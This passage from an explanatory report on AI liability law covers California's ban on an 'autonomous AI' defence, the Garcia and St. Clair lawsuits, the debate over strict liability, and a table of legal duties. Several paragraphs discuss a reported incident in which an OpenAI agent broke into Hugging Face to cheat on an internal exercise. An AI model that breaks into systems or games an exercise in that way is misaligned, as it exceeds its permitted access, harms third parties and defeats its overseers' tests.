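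Another Californian law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. If the mailbox assistant forwards invoices to a stranger, neither its builder nor the company that switched it on can argue in defence that the assistant acted on its own.

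The section doesn't make anyone liable by itself. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. When a person deliberately misuses a model, the last argument matters most, because the company will blame that person.

Some proposals would protect developers instead. According to a Wired report quoted by Currier (2026), OpenAI supported an Illinois bill in April 2026 that would shield AI developers from liability in some cases of mass harm. The report put the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

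### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known US ruling on whether a supplier of AI technology can be liable for another company's product came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and the maker of Character.AI. Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide earlier that year after long conversations with a chatbot on the app.

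Character.AI's founders worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA and left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot. In August 2024, Google rehired them and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The families' lawyers argued that the founders had developed the technology behind the app while at Google (Fortune, 2026).

In May 2025 the court let most of the claims proceed. It treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. It also accepted that Google might be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

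The court never decided whether the allegations were true. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view that such a claim can go forward, and other courts don't have to follow it.

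The Setzer case is also of limited help with misuse, because Setzer was both the app's user and its victim, and nobody was using the chatbot against somebody else. Google's alleged role also went well beyond selling access through an API. A model provider that had never heard of the furniture shop could argue that it took no part in designing the chatbot. If courts make substantial participation the test, a provider might increase its own legal risk by helping a builder improve its safeguards. The EU Directive avoids this problem because it bases a component maker's liability on the defect, not on how much the maker helped.

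In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, which is closer to the misuse cases, the plaintiff says that users had xAI's chatbot turn photographs of her into sexual images. Stone (2026) explains in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that she is suing only the chatbot's maker and that her complaint doesn't identify the users. Stone also describes the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that would apply product liability to developers and to businesses that misuse their tools.

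### The case for strict liability

In most US cases, a victim has to prove that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule for tiger owners, who are responsible for anyone the animal hurts.

Support for holding AI companies liable grew after the July attack on Hugging Face. By early October, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and the former competition regulator Lina Khan had all endorsed this, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* They didn't necessarily mean strict liability. Khan argued that existing law has no exemption for AI.

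In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is too hard to prove. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable for the employee's conduct. When an AI agent does the same, the victim has to show that the company itself was careless. Weil points out that nobody has established what counts as reasonable care in containing such a model, and that the company holds the evidence.

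Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous however careful people are. He suggests making the person who uses a model and the platform that hosts it jointly liable for the harm, even though the AI Act places few obligations on the platform.

Supporters also expect liability to change what companies do before release. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections in advance.

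Economists of law would hold liable the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In a supply chain, which party that is depends on the safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud through the writing assistant costs bank customers €100,000 a year. The builder could prevent €60,000 of it with log-in checks and daily limits costing €10,000. The model provider could prevent €20,000 with a better classifier costing €2 million. The classifier would not be worth the money for this product alone, but if it prevented as much fraud in each of 1,000 products, it would save €20 million a year.

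If only the provider is liable, it builds the classifier, but the builder adds log-in checks only if its contract requires them. The reverse happens if only the builder is liable. Making both liable gives each a reason to do its part, provided that courts divide damages according to what each could have prevented.

Joint liability also helps victims if one company can't pay. The furniture shop could not compensate many victims, and Kahn reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Without a claim against the supplier, some victims would get nothing.

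### Objections to strict liability

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Strict liability might fail to deter because the harm could exceed everything the company owns. A company worth €1 billion loses the same amount whether it causes €2 billion of damage or €20 billion, so liability gives it no further reason to be careful once the damage exceeds €1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. Victims also still have to show whose model did the damage, which may be impossible for a short text, so strict liability would often change little for fraud and harassment.

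Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that developers of open models should owe a duty of ordinary care. He rejects a special exemption for them, comparing it to the discredited rule that charities couldn't be sued for the harm they caused. A developer could meet the duty by testing a fine-tuned version before release and holding back a model that failed. Strict liability is much more demanding. If developers had to pay for everything people did with every copy, many would stop publishing weights, including for models that have done much more good than harm.

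The third drawback matters most for third-party products. A provider that had to pay for misuse in products it can't monitor would want more control over them. It could demand users' identities and conversation logs, raise its prices for risky uses, or stop selling access and offer the finished product itself. Moving users to the provider's own app might reduce some misuse, since that app has all of the provider's layers of safeguards. But it would leave customers with fewer suppliers, and some narrow products are safer than a general chat app.

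Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises the broader objection that lawsuits could bring dynamism "to a dramatic halt" in the software industry, where companies have long avoided most liability through their contracts. It also notes that US product law is less strict than people assume. Since 1998, the leading guidance for judges on design defects has been to weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, much as in negligence cases.

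The comparison with tigers and dynamite is strongest for companies that test dangerous agents themselves, as OpenAI did in July. In that case, no builder, customer or criminal stood between OpenAI and the harm. When a person deliberately misuses a model, that person is more to blame than the company that developed it. Even Weil treats such cases separately in The Cognitive Revolution's interview, *Liability for AI Harms*.

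A single rule for all AI harms therefore looks unwise. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for some kinds of AI but would keep existing rules for financial and legal advice. The rule for misuse could also vary by type of harm. Strict liability makes most sense for catastrophic abilities that only a few developers can create or withhold. For fraud and harassment, where the builder's log-in checks and the bank's payment controls matter more, holding each company to a duty of reasonable care would do less damage to open models and small builders than strict liability would.

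### Who owes what

| Party | Duty | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Inform builders about the model, keep documentation for the authorities | EU AI Act, Article 53 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Test it, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
| Developer of an open model | Copyright policy and training summary, plus all systemic-risk duties where they apply | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 |
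| Company that alters a model | A model provider's duties, normally only above a third of the original computing power | European Commission guidelines |
| Company that rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system | All the duties of a high-risk system's provider | EU AI Act, Article 25, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Supplier of a model or service for a high-risk system, probably including platforms | A written agreement on information, access and assistance | EU AI Act, Article 25, from the same dates |
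| Builder of a system that could make abusive sexual images | Reasonable and adequate safeguards, correction of misuse | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
| Maker of a defective product or component | Compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data | EU Product Liability Directive, as written into national law |
| Developer of a frontier model | Report critical incidents and, if large, publish how it manages catastrophic risks | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
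| Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | May not defend itself by blaming the AI's autonomy | California Civil Code, section 1714.46 |
| End user who commits fraud or harassment | Punishment and compensation, as for the same act without AI | Ordinary criminal and civil law |
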